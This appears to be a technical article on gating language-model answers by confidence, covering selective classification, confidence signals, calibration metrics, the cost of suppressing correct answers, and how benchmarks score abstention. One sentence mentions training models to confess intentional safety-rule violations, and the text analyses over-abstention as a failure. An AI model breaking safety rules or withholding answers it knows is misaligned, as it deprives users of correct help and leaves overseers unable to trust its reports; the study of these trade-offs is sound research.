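# Limiting the force of model answers by confidence without losing useful ones: calibration strategies and their evaluation

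## What it means to limit an answer's force by its confidence

Large language models nearly always produce an answer when asked a factual question, and some of those answers are wrong. Wrong answers tend to sound as fluent and assured as right ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by tone. One way to address this is to limit the force of each answer by confidence. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, then uses that estimate to decide whether to state it plainly, add a warning, make it vaguer or withhold it.

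Because confidence estimates are imperfect, a stricter rule for when to answer lets fewer errors through but also holds back more correct answers. Most research on the subject is about this tradeoff.

### Four answers to one question

Take the question of when Barack Obama was born, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use as an example. A model could respond in any of these ways:

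- withheld: "I don't know when he was born."
- hedged: "I think he was born on 4 August 1961, but I'm not sure."
- less specific: "He was born in the early 1960s."
- plainly asserted: "He was born on 4 August 1961."

Force is how strongly an output presents itself as something to believe or act on. Someone who gets the plain date may copy it straight onto a form, while someone who gets the hedged one will probably check it first. "Force" is a convenient umbrella term, and the papers use narrower ones. Yona and colleagues measure "decisiveness", which they define as the probability that a reader would give to a claim being true, judging from the response alone. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, use "linguistic assertiveness" for the degree of certainty that modal verbs, adverbs and similar cues convey, which is high for "it is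 certain that" and low for "there is a possibility that". They distinguish it from internal certainty, the probability that the model's computation assigns to an output, and point out that users normally have only the wording to go on. Both terms describe hedging well but are less useful for an answer that is withheld or one that claims less.

A model can lower the force of an answer by hedging or by giving less detail. A hedge keeps the same claim but expresses less confidence in it. A less detailed answer, such as "the early 1960s", states a smaller claim with full confidence. That claim is true whenever the exact date is true, and it stays true if the model has the day or the month wrong. A reply can also do both at once. The four answers therefore can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest, and the value of the vaguer one depends on what the reader wanted. It is useless for a passport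 form but is enough to work out whether Obama was alive for the first moon landing.

Force also applies to individual claims, and a reply can contain several. Yona and colleagues describe a response that states flatly that Obama is an American politician but hedges the year of his birth. A system could therefore soften one sentence of a long answer and leave the rest unchanged. With short factual questions, the reply and the claim are usually the same thing, which makes the counting much easier.

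### Confidence, gates and thresholds

Confidence is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. It is separate from the answer's tone, which can convey much more or much less certainty than the score. A good confidence score has both calibration (answers scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time) and discrimination (right answers get higher scores than wrong ones).

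A gate is a rule that sets the force of an answer, or withholds it, according to its confidence. The simplest gate has a single threshold, the confidence above which it releases an answer at full force. Below the threshold the reader gets "I don't know". Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this down as a pair of functions. For an input x, the first function, f, supplies an answer and the second, g, decides what happens to it:

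- if g(x) = 1, the system outputs f(x);
- if g(x) = 0, the system outputs "don't know".

With a confidence score κ(x) and a threshold θ, g(x) is 1 when κ(x) ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. (An answer that lands exactly on the threshold passes.)

A gate need not be all or nothing. A system could state answers plainly when its confidence is above 0.9, hedge them between 0.5 and 0.9, and withhold the rest. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, allows for this with a refusal function that runs from 0 (the system returns the answer) to 1 (the system abstains entirely), with partial abstention in between. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) also lets g take values between 0 and 1, but treats them as probabilities. When g is 0.7, the system gives its full answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise rejects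 the input.

In the counts below, abstention means giving no answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Wen and colleagues use the term more broadly to include expressions of uncertainty, so a hedged answer can count as an abstention under their definition but as an answer here.

Low confidence is also just one reason to hold an answer back. The survey's scheme also scores whether the question is answerable (it may be ambiguous, or ask for something nobody could know) and whether the question and response fit with human values such as safety and privacy. The system refuses outright if any score is zero. Wen and colleagues note that answerability and human values are hard to capture through a model's confidence. In the case of values, a model can be quite sure of a correct answer that it ought not to give. A confidence gate deals with doubtful knowledge and leaves answerability and values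 to other checks.

### A gate on 1,000 questions

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 factual questions with no gate and gets 750 of them right. Its error rate is 25%. Now put a gate in front of it that releases 600 of the answers and withholds 400. Of the released answers, 540 are right and 60 are wrong. (The numbers are invented, and round on purpose.) Every answer ends up in one of four places:

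| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Withheld | 210 | 190 | 400 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong, here 60 out of 600, or 10%, down from 25% without the gate. The suppression rate is the share of the model's correct answers that the gate withholds, here 210 out of 750, or 28%.

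Coverage and selective risk are standard quantities. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, coverage is the average value of g over all inputs, and selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. If an error costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing, that works out as 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10. The suppression rate follows from these two and the accuracy of the model without the gate:

suppression rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − selective risk) / ungated accuracy

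For the example this is 1 − 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.28. If a developer publishes coverage and selective risk but not the ungated accuracy (0.75 here), readers cannot tell how many good answers the gate discarded.

Of the 400 answers the gate withheld, 210 were right and 190 were wrong. A working gate can produce this result, because a low score only marks an answer as doubtful, and many doubtful answers are right. Whether withholding all 400 was worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, which varies from one use to another.

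This gate can be compared with two imaginary ones. A gate that ignored confidence and withheld 400 answers at random would release about 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones. Selective risk would stay at 25% and the suppression rate would rise to 40%, so the only effect would be that the model answered less. A perfect gate would release all 750 right answers and nothing else, for a coverage of 75% with no errors and no suppression. Real gates fall somewhere between these two, depending on their discrimination. The number of answers a gate releases is a poor guide to its quality, since it can release a sensible number and still pick the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* about models that choose between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. Their setting also shows that withholding an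 answer need not leave the user with nothing, because another system or a person may take over the question.

Papers use other terms for the loss of useful answers, and these do not all mean the same thing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an "over-abstention rate", the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. If all 1,000 questions in the example are answerable, that rate is 40% (400 out of 1,000), while the suppression rate is 28%. The gap comes from the 190 withheld answers that would have been wrong. The over-abstention rate counts them as failures, but the suppression rate leaves them out because the user lost no correct information. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use "utility tax" for the valid information a model gives up to reduce its errors. In the example, this is the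 210 correct answers withheld to get the error rate down to 10%.

### Two opposite failures

A gate can fail by releasing errors, as it does 60 times in the example, or by suppressing correct answers, as it does 210 times. Softer gates can fail in the same two ways through their wording. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how assertive language invites undue trust when the model's internal certainty is low, while hedged language leads users to doubt accurate information when certainty is high. Both failures do harm, but the second is easier to overlook. A confident error can embarrass someone later, whereas a suppressed correct answer goes unnoticed unless an evaluator checks what the model would have answered.

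Moving the threshold can eliminate either failure without improving the system. A threshold above every confidence score releases no errors, but it also suppresses all 750 correct answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk, although strictly the fraction becomes 0/0 because no answers are released. Yona and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a model can avoid all hallucinations, the usual name for a model's factual errors, by refusing whenever it is not certain, but that it would then be practically useless. A threshold of zero releases all 750 correct answers and all 250 errors.

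A falling error count proves very little by itself. The example gate cuts released errors from 250 to 60, a drop of 76%, but a system that released no answers would cut them by 100%. An evaluation therefore has to report coverage and selective risk together. Each setting of a gate produces one such pair, called its operating point, and moving the threshold changes the operating point.

### Where the idea comes from

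The practice is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. A rejection means that the machine declines to name the character. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for when to reject and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) worked out how rejections change the theoretical bounds on error. Later work on classifiers with a "reject option", including *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credits Chow's 1970 paper with the model that assigns penalties to both mistakes and rejections.

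Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known, but in practice they rarely are. In the following decades, many researchers built reject mechanisms into particular learning methods, mostly on the principle of refusing to classify when in doubt. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for the whole family and sought to describe the general trade-off between risk and coverage for learners that see only a finite sample. They were thinking of fields such as medical diagnosis, where partial coverage may be tolerable but errors are not.

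Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks, which underlie modern image recognition and language models. They wanted users to be able to set an acceptable error rate and have the system reject as many inputs as necessary to stay below it. They started from an error rate because Chow's approach requires someone to assign penalties to mistakes and rejections, and they doubted that anyone could do so sensibly for, say, a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver.

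Researchers apply largely the same scheme to language models. Wen and colleagues describe the typical method as estimating a model's confidence in its response and abstaining when the score falls below a threshold. This is selective classification with text instead of labels. An older image classifier can only name the object or abstain, but a language model can also write "I think" or give the decade instead of the day. Yona and colleagues (2026) call expressing uncertainty a third path beside answering and abstaining.

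The inherited measures do not capture hedging very well. Suppose the example gate hedged the 400 doubtful answers instead of withholding them. Every question would then receive an answer, so coverage would return to 100%, selective risk to 25% and the suppression rate to zero, as if there were no gate. Yet the reader would see warnings on 190 of the 250 errors, and also on 210 answers that did not need them.

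## Confidence signals, calibration and telling right answers from wrong

The gate in the 1,000-question example sorts answers by a confidence score. A language model computes many probabilities as it writes, but none of them is the probability that the finished answer is correct (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*). To get this score, developers have to estimate that probability from other signals, which differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

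### How each signal works

**Token probability.** A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token. The calculation takes little extra computation, but it needs the token probabilities, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, note that most companies selling access to frontier models don't provide them.

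Token probability also mixes up doubt about the fact with variation in phrasing, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. "4 August 1961" and "August 4th, 1961" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing. Performance also depends on which tokens are averaged. Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the answer alone and got an AUROC of 0.80 (a measure of ranking, defined below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they averaged over the whole output, including its formatting, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

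**P(True).** Here the model gets its own answer back and has to judge whether it is true. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, do this with the open model Qwen3-14B. They take the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) for the words "True" and "False" and compute

P(True) = σ(logit of "True" − logit of "False"), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

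A logit difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and no difference gives 0.5. This takes one extra pass through the model and generates no new text. If the logits are hidden, a developer can ask the model for its confidence in a second call, as Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

**Verbalized confidence** is a number that the prompt asks the model to give along with its answer. Asking for it adds a few tokens and works with any model, but the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In one test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Their average confidence was 98.5, but 83% of them were right. The prompt's wording also affects the number. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence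 again with equivalent prompts. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

The timing of the confidence estimate can matter even more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before solving a problem with confidence stated afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.500 (chance) to 0.791. The gains for factual recall were modest.

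**Agreement among samples.** The developer puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the wording, and counts how often the answers match. If seven of ten samples give 1961 for Obama's birth, two give 1963 and one gives 1959, the confidence in 1961 is 0.7. Semantic entropy is a refinement for answers that vary in phrasing. A second model groups two answers together only if each implies the other, and the entropy comes from the shares of the groups:

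−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0, so low entropy means high confidence. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Agreement is also misleading when the model repeats the same mistake. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all three further samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

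**Probes on hidden states.** Between reading a question and choosing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the answer is right. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and pass the sum through σ. Alves and Vermeersch trained one on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 weights and one constant. It adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and a large set of graded answers for training. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the state before the model has answered from probes that read it afterwards. Reading it before could save the computation of writing an answer that the gate would withhold.

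| Signal | Extra cost per question | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | almost none | token probabilities |
| P(True) | one short extra call | logits, or a number in text |
| Verbalized confidence | a few tokens | text only |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | several more answers | text only |
| Probe | almost none once trained | hidden states and graded answers |

No confidence signal is best everywhere. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) finds that, averaged over five models, token probability and semantic uncertainty separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence expressed in the wording. Meyer and colleagues, however, found that verbalized confidence clearly beat agreement among three samples. Drawing more samples may also gain little. Yang and colleagues tested ways to predict which mathematics problems a small Qwen model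 could solve. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 on macro-F1, a measure of classification quality, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

Zhang and colleagues add a signal from outside the current answer. Their system keeps a record of the model's graded past attempts, finds the 50 most similar ones on which it stated a similar confidence, and counts how many succeeded. If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 on a kind of task it usually gets right six times in ten, the record shows that 0.9 is too high. A second step shows the model this record and asks for a revised number, and the final score averages the results of the two steps. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten sampled answers did, while generating only one answer. The tasks were reasoning, coding and computer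 use, so the result may not carry over to recalling facts.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To illustrate the standard measures, suppose the 600 answers the example gate released all had a score of 0.95 and the 400 it withheld all had 0.70. If 540 of the released answers (90%) and 210 of the withheld answers (52.5%) were right, both scores were too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

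ECE = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.525| = 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10

The result depends partly on the choice of bins. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 equal-width bins, while Meyer and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Over all 1,000 answers:

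(540 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.95² + 210 × 0.30² + 190 × 0.70²) / 1,000 = 0.1675

Lower is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. It responds to both calibration and discrimination, and a formula due to Murphy, which Alves and Vermeersch use, separates them:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

For the example, this is 0.01375 − 0.03375 + 0.1875, which is the reliability error minus resolution plus uncertainty. The reliability error is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy of 75%. Uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 and depends only on how often the model is right.

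AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The example has 750 × 250 = 187,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 540 × 190 = 102,600 of them, and the scores tie in 72,300. The AUROC is (102,600 + 36,150) / 187,500 = 0.74. Only the order of the scores matters, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for signals whose numbers don't behave like probabilities.

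### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose another model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The average confidence matches the accuracy exactly, so the ECE is zero. But right and wrong answers get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. A gate releases all 600 right answers and all 400 wrong ones if its threshold is 0.6 or lower, and nothing if the threshold is any higher. Yona and colleagues (2026) use this case to show that calibration doesn't imply discrimination.

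A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch asked their small model to score its own answers, about 80% of which were right. These scores had an ECE of only 0.07, against 0.22 for the probe, but they were close to chance at ranking answers and took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores let through almost every answer, and 18% of the released answers were wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.88. At the same threshold, 5% of its released answers were wrong, and it suppressed 24% of the right ones.

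The Brier score didn't settle the comparison either. It was about 0.16 for both the probe and a constant score equal to the overall accuracy, because the probe's poor calibration cancelled out its better ranking.

Equal Brier scores can also hide differences between models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both score 0.103, but Claude answers 76% of the questions correctly and Gemini 83%. If each model gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, the Brier scores would be about 0.18 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini. Claude's actual confidence scores therefore improve on this baseline more than Gemini's do.

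### What recalibration can and cannot change

Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix. The developer grades a few hundred answers and fits a function that maps each raw score to a better probability. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, uses σ(αz + β), where z is the raw score and α and β are fitted parameters. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 in a two-way choice becomes 0.81. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

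Terven and colleagues fitted the logistic version to P(True) on 500 graded questions from TriviaQA. On new questions, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of verbalized confidence on TriviaQA from 0.247 to 0.020, and the AUROC stayed at 0.669.

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function m doesn't change which sets of answers a threshold can release, because a score κ is at or above a threshold θ exactly when m(κ) is at or above m(θ). In the running example, perfect recalibration changes 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.525, so a threshold of 0.65, which used to release all 1,000 answers, now releases only 600. This helps anyone who wants to set a threshold by its meaning. But the developer could have released the same 600 answers before recalibration with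 a threshold of 0.80, and the gate would still have suppressed 210 right answers to get selective risk down to 10%.

The flat steps of an isotonic fit can merge different scores, which removes some possible thresholds and never adds any. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, but with more than two options it can change the order of confidence between questions, because it affects the confidence of an answer with one strong rival differently from that of an answer with forty weak ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of GPT-4.1's token probabilities from 0.442 to 0.157 on a placement task, while the AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.623, a change small enough to be noise.

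Better ranking requires new information about the individual answers. Terven and colleagues used 8,000 graded answers to refit the old P(True) score, and its AUROC stayed at 0.779. When they used the same answers to train a model that reads the question and the proposed answer, the AUROC rose to 0.852.

### The size of the utility tax

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to measure how many correct answers a gate loses when its scores are well calibrated but rank answers only moderately well. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards high values, and for the wrong answers from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards low ones. They chose these shapes to resemble published confidence profiles of language models. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining loss had to come from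 the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. The estimated loss of valid answers was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

"Error rate" here means wrong answers as a share of all questions, including unanswered ones, so it is more lenient than selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong. Applied to 1,000 questions, the result at 0.71 leaves 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, which is an error rate of 5% but a selective risk of about 12%. Based on the same two distributions, a gate strict enough to reduce selective risk to 5% would release only about 20 right answers and one wrong one, and would suppress 97% of what the model got right.

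The percentages also depend on the assumed shapes, because AUROC doesn't determine how many right answers are suppressed at a given threshold. The running example has an AUROC of 0.74 and reduces errors to 6% of all questions while suppressing 28% of the right answers. The simulation has an AUROC only slightly lower, but would have to suppress about 48% of the right answers to reach the same 6%. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plot the whole trade-off instead of reporting AUROC alone.

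### How well current models discriminate

Yona and colleagues collect AUROC values from earlier studies, and these mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Yona and colleagues describe 0.95 as far above anything reported for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Those models are now old, and some newer results are higher.

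Meyer and colleagues report an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.937 for the verbalized confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for that of DeepSeek Flash. P(True) reached 0.959 for Claude. If accurate, these figures would make the utility tax small, but each model answered only 99 questions and made eight or nine errors. With eight errors, moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.125. TriviaQA also consists largely of well-known facts, while Yona and colleagues are most concerned about obscure ones. These results justify a larger test but don't show that the gap has closed.

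The medical evidence is similarly limited. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a discrimination score of 0.919 for GPT-5 on 108 questions. The much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873 and GPT-5 nano only 0.644, so discrimination didn't rise steadily with capability.

The broadest recent comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), is less encouraging. In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.649. Multiple choice probably lowers these figures somewhat, because low-confidence guesses are sometimes right. Older signals can do worse on harder sets. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy reaches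 0.70, P(True) 0.65 and verbalized confidence 0.58. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model built into a consumer device that states a confidence of about 99 for nearly every factual answer and has an AUROC of 0.471.

Measurements like these are easy to get wrong. Cacioli's first version reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, but the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number in the reply. Without those values, the AUROC was 0.800. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that several were right answers, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Scoring such answers as wrong makes a model look overconfident.

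### Is there a truth signal to find?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that the gap is inherently hard to close. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more facts, and much less from models getting better at separating what they know from what they don't. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of question, errors models make with high internal confidence, and attempts to train models to confess, which worked for intentional violations of safety rules but not for factual errors. If a model lacks the information needed to recognise an error, no method of reading its internals will recover that information.

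In Cacioli's comparison of successive models, AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Most of the gain came from removing errors, which fits the first part of this argument. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence, and it was almost as confident as before on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 is a counterexample, because it was about 8 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the confident errors that it still made. Discrimination can therefore improve without the removal of errors, although later Opus models showed no further gain in AUROC.

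Yona and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that training gives models an incentive to represent truth internally and current methods are too crude to extract it. On this view, researchers should keep building better probes. The strongest support comes from cases where a probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.915 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.669 for verbalized confidence. The probe also does well on a harder set of questions about entities, where the model is right only 21% of the time and the figures are 0.901 and 0.734.

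A successful probe may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which a reader could also learn from the text, rather than how to detect truth. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this by predicting whether an answer will be right before the model has stated it. A probe on the hidden states reaches 0.758, and a separate language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text reaches 0.770. The test includes only 45 wrong answers, too few to distinguish the two scores, so it doesn't show that access to the hidden states gives the probe an advantage.

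Yona and colleagues reply that the search for latent truth is worthwhile but relies on the strong assumption that one representation of truth covers the entire long tail of obscure facts. They doubt this and prefer that models express the uncertainty the models can already detect (faithful uncertainty). Research on transfer gives their view some support. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different ones. Its own method, which calibrates a single direction in the hidden states on fifty general questions, reaches an AUROC of 0.693.

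A gate can work without a universal truth signal, however, because it only has to rank answers to the questions it will actually receive. Developers can often collect graded examples of those. There is fairly good evidence that trained estimators beat a model's own reports on familiar material. They rank answers less well on unfamiliar material, but can still beat the model's reports. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA fell from 0.852 to 0.787 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but the original P(True) score fell further, from 0.779 to 0.648.

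## Measuring errors released and correct answers suppressed

A gate changes both how many errors reach the reader and how many correct answers are withheld. Benchmarks usually combine both into a single score to rank models. Any such score has to assign an abstention some value relative to a right answer and a wrong one, and most benchmarks don't state that value, even though it can determine which system ranks higher.

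### How common scores value an abstention

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention v. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that the usual scores fix v implicitly:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. It sets v to 0, so an abstention counts the same as an error.
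- Hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. It sets v to 1, so an abstention counts the same as a right answer.
- Correct answers minus wrong answers sets v to 0.5, midway between the two.
- Attempted accuracy is the share of released answers that are right, or 1 minus selective risk. It leaves abstentions out altogether.

A fifth score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. For the example gate it is 2 × 0.54 × 0.90 / (0.54 + 0.90) = 0.675.

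For the 1,000-question example, the table compares using no gate, the gate, and a gate that withholds 400 answers at random. Withholding answers improves the score only if their accuracy is below the value in the last column.

| Score | No gate | Example gate | Random gate | Withheld accuracy must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 54% | 45% | 0% (never) |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 37.5% |
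| Correct minus wrong | 500 | 480 | 300 | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | 75% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 6% | 15% | 100% |

The last column follows from the two models' totals on the scale with v. The model without a gate scores 750 points and the gated model scores 540 + 400v, so the gated model scores higher only if v is above 210/400 = 0.525, which is the accuracy of the answers it withheld. Accuracy, F1 and correct minus wrong therefore rank the model without a gate higher, while attempted accuracy and hallucination rate rank the gated model higher. The margin on correct minus wrong is small. If 11 fewer of the 400 withheld answers had been right, the gated model would have scored higher on that measure too.

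The result also depends on how hard the questions are. On a set of obscure facts, the doubtful answers might be right only 30% of the time, and the gate would then improve the score of correct minus wrong answers. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions, so a gate can look more useful on a benchmark than it would be in ordinary use.

A single score can mislead. The random gate cuts the hallucination rate from 25% to 15% without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, a weakness of the metric that Zhang, Wang and colleagues also describe. Attempted accuracy doesn't reward random withholding, but it ignores how many questions a system leaves unanswered, so a gate that released only one answer out of 1,000 would score 100% if that answer were correct.

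In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a study of checking scientific claims, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) explicitly assign no penalty to abstaining, a penalty to wrongly rejecting a claim, and a larger one to wrongly supporting a claim. Under these penalties alone, no system could beat one that always abstains. They therefore aim for the lowest selective risk at a given level of coverage.

### F1 and SimpleQA Verified

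F1 became a standard score for short factual questions through SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* by removing duplicates and faulty answer keys, and kept F1 as the main score.

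With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, the formula is

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Suppose a model now answers one of the n questions, with probability p of being right. The numerator rises by 2p on average. The denominator rises by 1, because an abstention has a weight of 1 and an answer has a weight of 2. The expected score rises if p is greater than c / (2c + 2i + n), which is half the current F1.

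Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They prove that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score. But the formula implies a lower threshold for most models, equal to half the model's F1. A model with an F1 of 0.40 gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never rises above 50%.

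F1 therefore gives an abstention a value between the ones it has under accuracy and under correct minus wrong, depending on the model's own F1 score. *Thomson* (2026), a model developer's technical report, describes abstention under F1 as "neither free nor fatal". For a weak model, though, abstaining scores only a little better than a wrong answer. At an F1 of 0.20, an abstention is worth a tenth of a right answer, even though weak models have the most errors to hold back.

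Two older models tested by Haas and colleagues show how much F1 can conceal. These are their results as counts per 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 28.3 | +29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 278 | 691 | 31 | 28.2 | −413 |

Gemini gave 86 more right answers and 528 more wrong ones, but the F1 scores are tied. A student checking trivia might accept that tradeoff, but few people checking drug doses would.

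Grading rules also determine what counts as an abstention. Under SimpleQA Verified's instructions, a response that hedges but settles on one answer gets the same grade as a plain statement of that answer. A system therefore gains nothing on this benchmark by hedging its doubtful answers, even if the hedges help readers. But "around 100k" counts as not attempted when the right figure is 120,000, while "100k" counts as wrong. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one was incorrect under the original SimpleQA instructions and is not attempted under the new ones, so measured error and abstention rates can change even when the model does not.

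### The AA-Omniscience Index

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use correct minus wrong instead. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. With p for partially correct answers and a for abstentions, the score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

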